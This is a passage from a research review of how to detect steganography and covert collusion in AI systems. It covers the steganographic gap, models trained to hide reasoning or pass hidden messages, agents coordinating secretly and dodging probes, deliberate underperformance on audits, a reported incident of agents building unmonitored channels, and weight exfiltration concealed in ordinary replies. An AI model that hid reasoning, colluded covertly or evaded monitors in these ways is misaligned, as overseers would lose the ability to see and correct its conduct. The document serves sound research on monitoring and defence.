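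This measure can detect hidden information even when hiding it leaves the output distribution unchanged. In the 40-bit example with a fresh secret for each reply, suppose the task is to name the secret bit. A receiver with the code improves its accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the sentinel stays at 50%, so the normalised gap is 1. But the auditor has to know the secrets, or find a task whose answers depend on them, and needs a receiver that will use the code.

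The method also requires that the auditor can intercept the text and replay it to both readers, and can score their responses without causing real-world effects. The hidden content must affect those responses during the test. Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions, because they are text and the auditor can run any resulting actions in an isolated environment.

The definition uses the best score each reader could achieve, which auditors approximate by prompting. If the prompt fails to bring out the sentinel's full ability, the measured gap is too large and may cause a false alarm. If it fails to bring out the receiver's full ability, the auditor may miss a code.

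### Codes planted on purpose

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. In the first experiment, the receiver saw a plain reasoning trace and the sentinel saw the same trace with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Both were the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. A 3-billion-parameter sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher, because it had more to gain from a stronger model's reasoning.

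Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers first had the model write out all numbers as words. Without this step, the gap on mathematical problems was at most 0.15 even when every word was encoded, apparently because the sentinel could follow the calculations from the digits alone.

The second experiment used codes that models learn in training. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using certain strings in reasoning they needed for a task. The models substituted other strings but still solved the task the same way. They also replaced related strings that had not appeared in training.

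Anwar and colleagues adapted that study's puzzle, in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. They trained three versions of a small Qwen model. The first reasoned normally, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
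| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |

In the first row, the traces improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the sentinel's by about 4. The sentinel lacks two code words in both of the other rows, but the gaps are very different, perhaps because a sentinel that already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can work out the other two from context. Sentinels that had to think longer about a trace had smaller gaps and more often worked out what the words meant, so the gap depends partly on how much effort the sentinel puts in.

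In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a substitution cipher while writing programs with a backdoor that opens on a secret input. The audit task was to recover that input from the trace. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, the gap grew for every sentinel. Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5 had larger gaps than those based on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may partly understand each other's ciphers, or that the newer models have stricter safeguards. If the newer models refused to decipher the text, the extra gap does not measure how well the cipher hides its content.

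The loan experiment tested a code that anyone can read. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. In the data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted, while the applicants' finances predicted the decision only 70% of the time. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality.

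Given these summaries, the untrained base model and the trained model each predicted the decision 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1 because the summaries improved the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and that of the base model, which had started lower, by about 22.

On a second task, naming the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything from the summaries and the gap was zero. But a reader could have named the nationality from the summaries if it had known that a negative tone meant the applicant was English. A zero gap can therefore mean that both readers missed information that was there.

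In a further test, Anwar and colleagues planted six codes in loan summaries, ranging from headings in capitals to unfavourable readings of an applicant's career. The receiver was right every time, while a sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries was right 48% to 74% of the time, depending on the code. The resulting gaps of 27 to 52 points were not all due to secrecy. The heading code had the largest gap because its summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When the sentinel first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. Another code described applicants favourably if they were to be accepted and unfavourably if not. The sentinel would have been right every time if it had followed the tone, but it had not learned to do so and scored 72%.

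### What the gap can miss

A trace can hide some information while leaving other information readable. When Anwar and colleagues left the digits readable in their Rot13 traces, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, but the gap for noticing planted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" rose sharply. The measure also misses hidden content that affects no decision the auditor tests, such as a watermark identifying the model.

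Hidden content may also have no effect until after the audit. The receiver might store an instruction and act on it later, or need information that is available only in deployment. Anwar and colleagues prove that the second case can produce a gap of zero. In their construction, the answer to the audit task is 0 or 1, and the deployed system later receives a random bit. The sender encrypts a 0 if the answer and the random bit agree, and a 1 if they differ. During the audit, the receiver can decrypt the message, but the result looks random even to it. Once the receiver has the other bit, it can always work out the answer.

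A related theorem shows that a sender can evade any finite list of audit tasks by encrypting a coin toss unrelated to them. Knowing the toss helps with none of the listed tasks, so every gap is zero, but the gap is 50 points on the unlisted task of naming the toss. To evade the whole list this way, the sender must hide something useless for every task on it. Adding tasks can therefore only reduce what a sender can hide undetected, and if an auditor tests for the harms that matter most, what the sender can still hide is less harmful.

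These results assume that the receiver uses the text as well as it can. A model that recognises the audit might deliberately do worse. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be harder than in an ordinary evaluation, because ignoring the trace altogether would look suspicious. The model would instead have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing which sentinel the auditor had chosen.

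A positive gap can also arise when nothing is hidden. If the text is a noisy clue to the answer, a capable receiver might reach 69% accuracy while a weak sentinel stays at 50%. Repeating the audit with several sentinels of different abilities helps identify such cases. A gap that persists with the strongest sentinels is better evidence of a code.

### How many cases a gap needs

Each case ends in a right or wrong answer, so the auditor only has to estimate proportions. To detect a difference d between two accuracies near 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the auditor needs about

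(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/d²

cases for each accuracy. For a 5-point difference, that is about 1,570 cases per arm, meaning per reader and condition. For a difference of 48 points, as in the coin experiment with four code words, it is only 17. The number k of possible traces does not appear in the formula.

The calculation applies directly if the two readers do equally well without the text, because the auditor then only needs to compare their accuracies with the text. Estimating the full gap requires four accuracies, one for each reader with and without the text, which doubles the variance. If each accuracy is measured on separate cases, the auditor needs about 3,140 cases per arm to detect a 5-point gap.

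Giving both readers the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If exactly one reader is right on 20% of cases, about 620 shared cases are enough to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy. Collecting more answers per case reduces random variation but cannot fully replace new cases. Anwar and colleagues used 1,320 school mathematics problems, 1,000 harder multiple-choice questions and 400 coin sequences, usually with five traces per question and ten answers per trace. Even with one answer per case, 400 separate cases per arm would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 points in accuracy.

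The number of cases needed per task rises slowly as an auditor tests more tasks. An auditor who tries 20 tasks and wants an overall false-alarm rate of 5% needs about 3,000 cases per arm for each task. Rare signals require many more cases. If only 1% of traces contain a code, and those traces have a gap of 50 points, the average gap across all traces is half a point. Detecting it takes about 157,000 cases per arm, unless the auditor can tell which traces to examine.

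The auditor needs fewer samples but can't make any claim about hidden information in general. The result applies to one task and one sentinel. It doesn't measure the number of hidden bits, because one bit can produce the largest possible gap if it decides the answer, and a long message produces no gap if it affects no answers. A negative result also has a margin of error. If two accuracies based on 1,570 cases each are equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 3.5 percentage points either way.

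### Hiding a message and reasoning through it

A model may be able to pass on a hidden message but not reason through hidden text. Schulz and colleagues compared three skills. In messaging, a model hides given numbers in an ordinary answer. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an obviously strange format. In steganographic reasoning, it solves a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question, and records each intermediate result in the answer's formatting, such as which words are bold.

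The hidden problems were running totals and a shell game, in which the model follows a ball under five moving cups. Models can compute some running totals internally, so solving one doesn't prove they used the hidden notes. A long shell game is harder to follow without notes.

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models an explanation of the code and two worked examples. Several could hide a given message accurately without making the monitor, GPT-5-mini, suspicious, but almost none could reason through hidden text both accurately and inconspicuously. The models recorded the first few results correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models worked out the first steps internally and then wrote them down, which is hiding a message rather than reasoning through hidden text.

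Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. In steganographic reasoning, it recorded only 69% of the intermediate results correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate correct examples, worked better. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95% of values correctly. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 training steps.

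| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
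| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because a model has to do everything in one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. In messaging, the model writes the visible answer and encodes a value it already has. In encoded reasoning, it reads its last result, calculates the next and writes that down. Steganographic reasoning requires all of these steps at once. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

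It does fit the one task on which hidden reasoning was easy to learn. The model tries several ways of packing weighted items and reports the best. The choice of which packings to try is arbitrary, so the model can use the first few items as binary digits without making the answer worse. Of nine models given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 succeeded. It recorded all 24 intermediate results correctly and got the final hidden answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning.

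With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter model also learned to do this, reaching 100% encoding accuracy within about twenty steps. When the reward depended only on the final hidden answer, the smaller model stayed at chance. A 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% accuracy on the final answer by step 30. The prompt described the code, but the reward did not encourage the model to use it.

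Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value to check that successful models used their hidden notes. After the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, as expected of a model that reads its notes, and others produced values that matched neither the correct sequence nor the one the error would produce. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used their notes.

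The study is reassuring about ordinary text, because models struggled to learn hidden reasoning even with explicit instructions and training. But it applied the strongest training methods to models below the frontier, and in each setting only the more capable model learned hidden reasoning. The formatting codes may also be harder to learn than untested ones.

### Testing for the ability itself

Some tasks require more reasoning than a model can do internally. If a model can't disguise its reasoning in the trace, and the trace contains no reasoning about such a task, an auditor can infer that the model is probably not doing the task.

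Shiromani and colleagues, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), look for this ability through transfer learning, or how training on one task affects performance on another. They aim to establish whether a model has the ability, so that its developers can better assess its safety. This differs from measuring the steganographic gap, since a model may have the ability and never use it. If training on one task doesn't improve performance on another, the reason could also be the choice of training tasks rather than a lack of ability.

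### Information about an output and about misconduct

A monitor can also miss misconduct when the reasoning isn't encoded. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to predict some property of its output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The paper defines uplift as the best possible accuracy with the reasoning minus the best possible accuracy from the prompt alone. The uplift is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. If I is 0.02 nats, for example, reading the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

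A trace must carry information about the output to be useful to this monitor, but that is not sufficient. For example, a trace might determine every variable name in a program, and so carry many bits about the output, yet reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

A real monitor can fall short of the best possible one in two ways. It may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to (the information gap), or fail to recognise cheating even when it knows the output (elicitation error). A private code widens the information gap, but the gap disappears if the monitor uses the audited model itself to predict the output, just as that model serves as receiver in the steganographic gap. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, in which case improving the monitor's judgement would help more than training it to break codes.

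They also trained models to write reasoning that is more informative about their outputs. The reward compares an output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability over 16 reasoning traces for the same prompt. Like other contrastive estimates, this one has a ceiling, which is log₂ 16, or 4 bits per output, before an adjustment for length. In one experiment, a mathematics environment accepted any negative number as correct. A model that was also rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to give negative answers after reasoning that looked genuine. Adding the information reward reduced this behaviour.

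*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a follow-up, applied the method to three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The causes were training to shorten the reasoning, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three models. In principle, a private code could earn the same reward as plain English, because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, but the reasoning in the original experiments remained almost fully legible.

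### Messages hidden in images

In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (October 2026), Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture. The model draws by writing SVG code, which specifies the shape, position and colour of every object. A new session of the same model then saw a screenshot, without the SVG code or an agreed scheme for hiding messages, and had to say whether it contained a message and what the message was.

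In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable represented letters by the heights of objects, with taller objects for later letters in the alphabet. Most of these pictures were night skylines in which each building stood for a letter. In another picture, the heights of stars above a lake spelled out "The monster acts on the moonshine module". Its 34 letters could carry up to 160 bits if they were chosen at random.

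Dellinger (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that Fable chose its own method of hiding the message. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of the 50 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 94% for its success rate.

Two sessions can therefore share a convention without ever communicating, but a model from a rival company can share it too. An auditor using GPT-6 Astra as the sentinel would probably find only a small steganographic gap. The readers also knew they were looking for a message, which makes the task easier than routine monitoring. The test shows that a current model can devise a code and send a sentence in it, but it does not test whether the model can use the hidden text to compute.

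### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Two other studies suggest that hidden reasoning is still rudimentary. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) found that models could not normally hide even short messages from a monitor, but could succeed with an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code. *NEST* (2026) tested 34 models and found only the simplest hidden reasoning, such as acrostics in counting tasks. It concludes that agents do not yet need monitoring for steganography, although the capability is improving.

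OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less optimistic. It examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve the second. The researchers call these imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The steganographic gap would not detect reasoning that a model does entirely internally, because neither reader would have any text to use.

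The experiments tested different skills under different conditions.

| Study | What the model had to do | How researchers elicited it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skaf and colleagues | Reason without penalised strings | Reinforcement learning | Learned substitutes and extended them to new strings |
| Zolkowski and colleagues | Hide a short message from a monitor | Prompting | Succeeded only with extra help |
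| Kezin and colleagues | Hide a sentence in a picture | Prompting | GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of 50 |
| *NEST* | Reason inside unrelated text | Prompting | Only simple codes in counting tasks |
| Schulz and colleagues, ordinary answers | Reason inside unrelated text | Prompting and two kinds of training | Reliable only after supervised fine-tuning, and not for every model |
| Schulz and colleagues, packing task | Reason through arbitrary choices | Prompting and two kinds of training | Succeeded with all three methods |

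Most of the disagreement comes from treating these skills as one. Models can already replace forbidden words and send a hidden sentence, but neither skill shows that a model can carry out a long calculation inside text about something else. The packing task shows that it can when the visible answer leaves enough arbitrary choices. *NEST*'s conclusion is therefore too broad for agents whose work contains many such choices. Schulz and colleagues single out variable names in computer code as a channel that monitors should examine. A program with 100 variables, each with four equally natural names, can carry 200 bits in its choice of names.

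## Experiments: covert coordination between agents

A hidden message between agents matters because of what the recipient does with it, so an auditor can look for its effect on the agents' actions. In the usual formulation of secret collusion, from Motwani and colleagues (2024), agents work together against the rules their designer intended and use steganography to conceal their communication. They must agree beforehand on the set of possible secret messages and how to encode and decode them. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents can identify willing partners through clues in a public discussion, sometimes without any instruction to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

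### Coordination as statistical dependence

Two agents act independently if knowing one agent's action doesn't help to predict the other's. The probability of each pair of actions is then the product of the two separate probabilities. Honest agents often share information, such as a market price, so a fairer standard is conditional independence, which means that one agent's action doesn't help to predict the other's once the shared information is known.

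Suppose two trading agents each raise, hold, lower or withdraw their price every hour. Acting independently, each chooses all four actions equally often, so they match 25% of the time. If a hidden signal makes them choose the same action in one hour out of five, the match rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%, and the total variation distance from independence is 0.15. An auditor who counts matches needs about 100 hours to bring both error rates to 5%. If the signal might pair the actions differently, so that one agent's "raise" goes with the other's "hold", the auditor has to compare the frequencies of all 16 pairs, which takes about 200 hours.

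Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane proved in 2016 that the worst-case number of samples needed to test whether two agents act independently is proportional to the larger of √(ab)/ε² and a^(2/3)b^(1/3)/ε^(4/3). Here a and b are the numbers of actions available to the two agents, with a ≥ b, and ε is the distance from independence. When both agents have k actions, the requirement is proportional to k/ε². It grows with k because testing against a known distribution takes samples proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes, and there are k² possible pairs of actions. The table uses ε = 0.15 and sets the constant factors to one.

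| What the auditor compares | Samples |
|---|---|
| Four actions with four actions | 180 |
| 100 stock messages with 100 stock messages | 4,400 |
| 2⁴⁰ messages with four actions | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 2⁴⁰ messages with 2⁴⁰ messages | 5 × 10¹³ |

The last comparison would take about 1,500 years at a thousand pairs a second. Comparing actions therefore takes far less time than comparing whole messages, provided the code affects an action the auditor records.

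Conditional independence is harder to test, because an auditor who sees a state of the shared information only once can't tell whether the agents' actions vary together in that state. In 2018, Canonne, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart worked out how many samples are needed when each agent has two actions and the shared information has m possible states. The number is max(√m/ε², min(m^(7/8)/ε, m^(6/7)/ε^(8/7))). With ε = 0.15 and constants set to one, that is about 44 samples for one state, 2,800 for a thousand states, and 1.2 million for a million states.

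Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that testing for conditional dependence is impossible when the actions and the shared information are continuous. Any test that holds its false-alarm rate to a set limit in every conditionally independent case will detect no dependent case more often than that limit. An agent's full prompt, like a continuous value, almost never repeats, so the auditor has to assume that only some parts of it matter.

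### Agents that share a cause

Copies of one model, or agents that read the same news, can act alike without signalling. Consider three pairs of agents that each choose between holding and lowering a price, and match 82% of the time:

- **Copies.** Both run the same model on an unchanging prompt and hold 90% of the time. They match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but their actions are independent.
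- **News readers.** Both hold 90% of the time after good news and 10% of the time after bad news, which are equally common. Their actions are dependent, but independent once the news is known.
- **Signallers.** Each holds half the time. A hidden signal makes them match in 64% of hours, and chance makes them match in half of the rest. Their actions remain dependent whatever public information the auditor takes into account.

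An independence test doesn't flag the copies, but it flags the news readers after about 20 hours. To avoid flagging them, the auditor must know which news they read. If both also read a source that the auditor hasn't recorded, they look like signallers, and taking more samples makes the test more likely to flag them wrongly.

Shuffling one agent's record to see how often matches occur by chance has the same weakness, because it also separates the agent's actions from the news that caused them. The auditor should shuffle actions only among hours with the same news.

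Dependence tests can also miss coordination. If two agents always hold because each has settled on holding as the obvious choice, neither agent's action varies, so their actions are statistically independent.

### Monitoring a population from outside

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a detector for platforms where agents from several companies interact and no company can inspect the others' models. It uses the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and may see only some of the agents. The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

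- mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who wins an auction;
- changes in that relationship when the auditor shuffles the agents' identities;
- unusual word frequencies;
- timing patterns;
- patterns in tool calls.

The auditor runs honest groups as controls and sets the threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed it.

This detector has no measured detection rates yet. Ghanem labels all the result figures as illustrative placeholders. Ghanem plans to run groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents in auctions, peer review and code review, with at least 30 repetitions. An adversary would rewrite its code for up to eight rounds, keeping a change only if it lowers the detector's score and still delivers enough hidden bits.

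Shared causes could also affect this design. Shuffling identities works only if honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier with lower costs will win more auctions even without a covert signal. The honest control groups therefore need the same differences between agents as the groups under audit.

Cachin's limit, which holds for any test, also applies to these traces. In the form Ghanem uses, the detection rate is at most α + √(D/2), where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the KL divergence in nats between honest and colluding traces. If D is 0.005 per episode and α is 1%, a detector can catch at most 6% of colluding groups from one episode and 51% from 100 independent episodes.

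### Rewording a message

An auditor who can replay an agent's prompt can rule out shared causes by changing only the wording of a message and checking whether the recipient acts differently. The news, the recipient's memory and the model stay the same, so they can't explain a difference.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested covert coordination in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek v4-flash. One seller's messages came from a script. When they carried a code, a first letter of S was the signal for a partner to hold its price, and L was the signal to lower it. Apart from the code, the S and L versions of each remark meant the same thing.

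1. Take the partner's logged prompt and sample five replies to the original message.
2. Have another model reword the message without changing its meaning, and sample five more replies.
3. Classify each reply as raising, holding, lowering or withdrawing the price, and measure the total variation distance between the two sets.
4. Repeat with an outsider, which is a new copy of the partner's model that gets the same prompt without the private instructions and notes.
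5. Subtract the outsider's distance from the partner's.

If the rewording accidentally changes the meaning, both listeners should react, and the subtraction largely removes the effect. Each distance also needs a correction for chance, because two sets of five replies to the same message differ by 0.25 on average when the agent holds or lowers with equal probability. Denamganaï therefore samples another five replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to that message.

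The table shows the resulting gap between partner and outsider, and how many of ten markets Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as collusive after reading every seller's messages. The last two rows cover different hours of the same ten markets.

| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 |
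| Shared bonus, openly stated plan | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 |
| Code, and words that agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 |
| Code, and words that contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 |

The gap was large in all three rows with a code and near zero in the others. The message monitor flagged almost every market because ordinary sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the scripted seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

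Each row required 1,840 replayed replies, from 40 market hours, two listeners and 23 replies per listener. Eight of the 23 measured whether the listener responded to the meaning of messages. The number of possible messages doesn't affect how many replies the auditor needs, because the auditor compares only actions. At a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor needs about 11 replies to each version to detect a 59-percentage-point difference in how often a listener chooses one particular action. If the agents use the code in only one message out of ten, the average difference shrinks to 6 points and the auditor needs about 1,100 replies to each version.

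Rewording half the messages in a live market would be simpler, but an auditor who compares only overall action frequencies could miss the code. If S and L are equally common and the partner guesses when it sees neither, it holds half the time whether or not the auditor rewords the messages. Replaying the same prompt reveals the change because the auditor compares replies to one particular message.

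A zero gap is informative only if the replay works. Denamganaï set minimum standards in advance and checked, for example, that the partner's most common replayed action was the one in the log. This held for 84% of the sampled hours in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. Such checks matter because a zero can come from a bug, as every unexplained zero did in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of a real incident.

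The experiment shows that the method can detect a code that agents were instructed to use in their wording, but it doesn't establish how often the method would flag an honest pair. Each gap pools ten markets, so there are only three results without a code. Even if all three count as correct, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The method also misses codes in the choice of what to say, because rewording preserves them. If the convention comes from the model's weights, the outsider shares it and the gap shrinks. Agents that expect the test could authenticate their messages and ignore altered ones.

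### Reading agents' activations

An auditor can reword only messages that appear in the logs. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a software vulnerability to build unmonitored channels, then used them to coordinate attacks. They instead read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

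The NARCBench benchmark trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on committees of four agents. In half of the runs, two agents are told to secretly steer the vote and can plan in a private channel. The probe scores each agent, and a rule then combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest or by comparing the top two with the other two.

On the committee tasks, colluding groups almost always scored higher than honest ones. The probes also worked on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count through table talk. For each of four open-weight models, the best method ranked a colluding group above an honest one at least 99% of the time.

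Performance fell on six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news. The best method on these tasks caught 38% of colluding groups at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. It did no better on uninstructed collusion, where agents approved each other's work without enough information to check it. The five methods' ranking accuracy ranged from 49% to 73%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had colluded or merely judged badly.

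A probe may also respond to a shared cause instead of collusion. In NARCBench, every colluder was told to collude and no honest agent was. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) therefore added agents that received the same instruction but declined it. It also included groups in which every agent saw a public note favouring the colluders' option, so that agents could support it without colluding.

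A probe trained with the original method could not distinguish colluders from agents that declined to collude. A probe trained on this harder comparison caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But it still relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' context, its accuracy in ranking colluders above decliners fell from 100% to 61%.

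A different probe was trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. It was better at recognising the decision to collude, but it caught only 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier given every agent's public position in the discussion caught just 5% of attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote.

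Agents can also evade a fixed threshold. With one way of combining the scores, detection fell from 87% to 55% when the agents knew about the monitor and the colluders tried to avoid it. False alarms fell too, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only told to evade the probe, and agents trained to evade it might do so better.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest groups. NARCBench's unfamiliar tasks include only 36 honest runs, so a nominal 1% rate allows no false alarms among them, and the true rate could still be 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 honest groups without a false alarm, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to similar tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced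 rates of 2.5% and 4.0%.

### When one group in a thousand colludes

Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 groups, of which 100 collude. A detector with an 86% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 86 colluding groups and 999 honest ones, so a flagged group has a 7.9% chance of colluding. The table shows the same calculation for other measured detection rates, assuming the nominal false-alarm rates are correct.

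| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged group colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and Rahman's main probe | 86% | 1% | 7.9% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Their probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Rose and colleagues, unfamiliar tasks | 38% | 1% | 3.7% |

More episodes from a flagged group can settle whether it is colluding if the detector's errors are independent. With the main probe, each new flag multiplies the odds of collusion by 86, and each clean episode multiplies them by 0.14. One more flag raises the chance of collusion from 7.9% to 88%, and a second raises it to 99.8%. With a detection rate of 38%, reaching 99% takes three more flags, or about eight more episodes on average if the group is colluding.

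An auditor who checks after every episode also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a correction that uses each episode's p-value, the probability p that an honest group would score at least as high. The auditor converts each p-value to the factor (1 − p + p ln p)/(p(ln p)²), multiplies the factors, and flags the group when the product reaches 1/α. If the p-values are valid, the chance of ever flagging an honest group is at most α, however often the auditor checks. A p-value of 1% gives a factor of 4.5, so four such episodes in a row are enough to flag a group at α = 1%.

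Rose and colleagues also propose clearing a group when the product falls below a chosen limit. This rule does not guarantee a miss rate below that limit, although they state that it does. A group that hides its collusion perfectly produces the same p-values as an honest one, so its product eventually falls below any limit and the auditor clears it. They have not yet tested the sequential method in practice.

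Repeated flags are much weaker evidence of collusion when the detector makes the same mistake each time. For example, an honest group with a legitimate private instruction might trigger a probe in every episode. If 0.5% of honest groups do so, about 500 of them will remain flagged alongside at most 100 colluding groups. The chance that a persistently flagged group colludes then stays below 17%, however many episodes the auditor adds.

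Further samples are then more useful if they come from a test with different weaknesses. If the rewording test used 1,840 replayed replies per group, the number used per condition in the market experiment, it would need about 2 million for the 1,085 groups flagged in the first example and 184 million for all 100,000 groups. Screening first avoids most of those replays, but the rewording test then can't catch the 14 colluding groups that the probe missed.

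## Verification: bounding hidden capacity by regenerating outputs

All the tests so far look for evidence that something is hidden. An auditor who has the weights, the prompt and the random seed can instead calculate the most that could be hidden, without knowing what code a sender might use. A sender hides a message in sampled text by choosing between possible wordings, but in an honest system the seed determines those choices, so only one reply is possible, apart from the effects of small numerical errors.

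In the 40-bit example with a varying secret, an auditor without the seed can't detect the hiding, however many replies they examine. An auditor who has the seed can compute the one version of each reply that an honest system would have sent. Half the time, that version signals the wrong bit, so the sender has to send a different one. If regeneration is exact, checking seven replies exposes the sender with a probability of more than 99%.

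### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to stealing model weights. An attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model wants to send the weights to an outside accomplice by hiding them in ordinary replies. The owner can't close this channel, because the service has to send text to its customers. The defence has four steps.

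1. A secure log records every prompt and reply, together with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks logged replies at random.
3. It feeds each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position.
4. It applies the logged seed to these scores to find the token an honest server would have sent at each position, and compares it with the token actually sent.

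Each prediction in step 3 uses the tokens actually sent, so one mismatch doesn't cause others. The model also processes all positions in a single pass, which typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating the reply.

### Why regeneration is almost exact

Many systems sample by adding a random number, determined by a seed, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If "Sure" has a total of 3.20 and "Certainly" has 3.19, a numerical difference of 0.02 between two computers could change which one is chosen. If "Certainly" had a total of 1.20 instead, ordinary numerical noise would almost never change the choice.

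Such differences arise because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. That order depends on the type of processor and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that where they differed there were typically only two or three alternatives. This leaves so little room for variation that about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. Without seeds, the word-matching test used far more.

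The amount of noise depends on the service. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same seed and arranged them in a tree that branches wherever replies diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. For Llama-3.1 8B, which they ran on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

### From mismatches to a limit in bits

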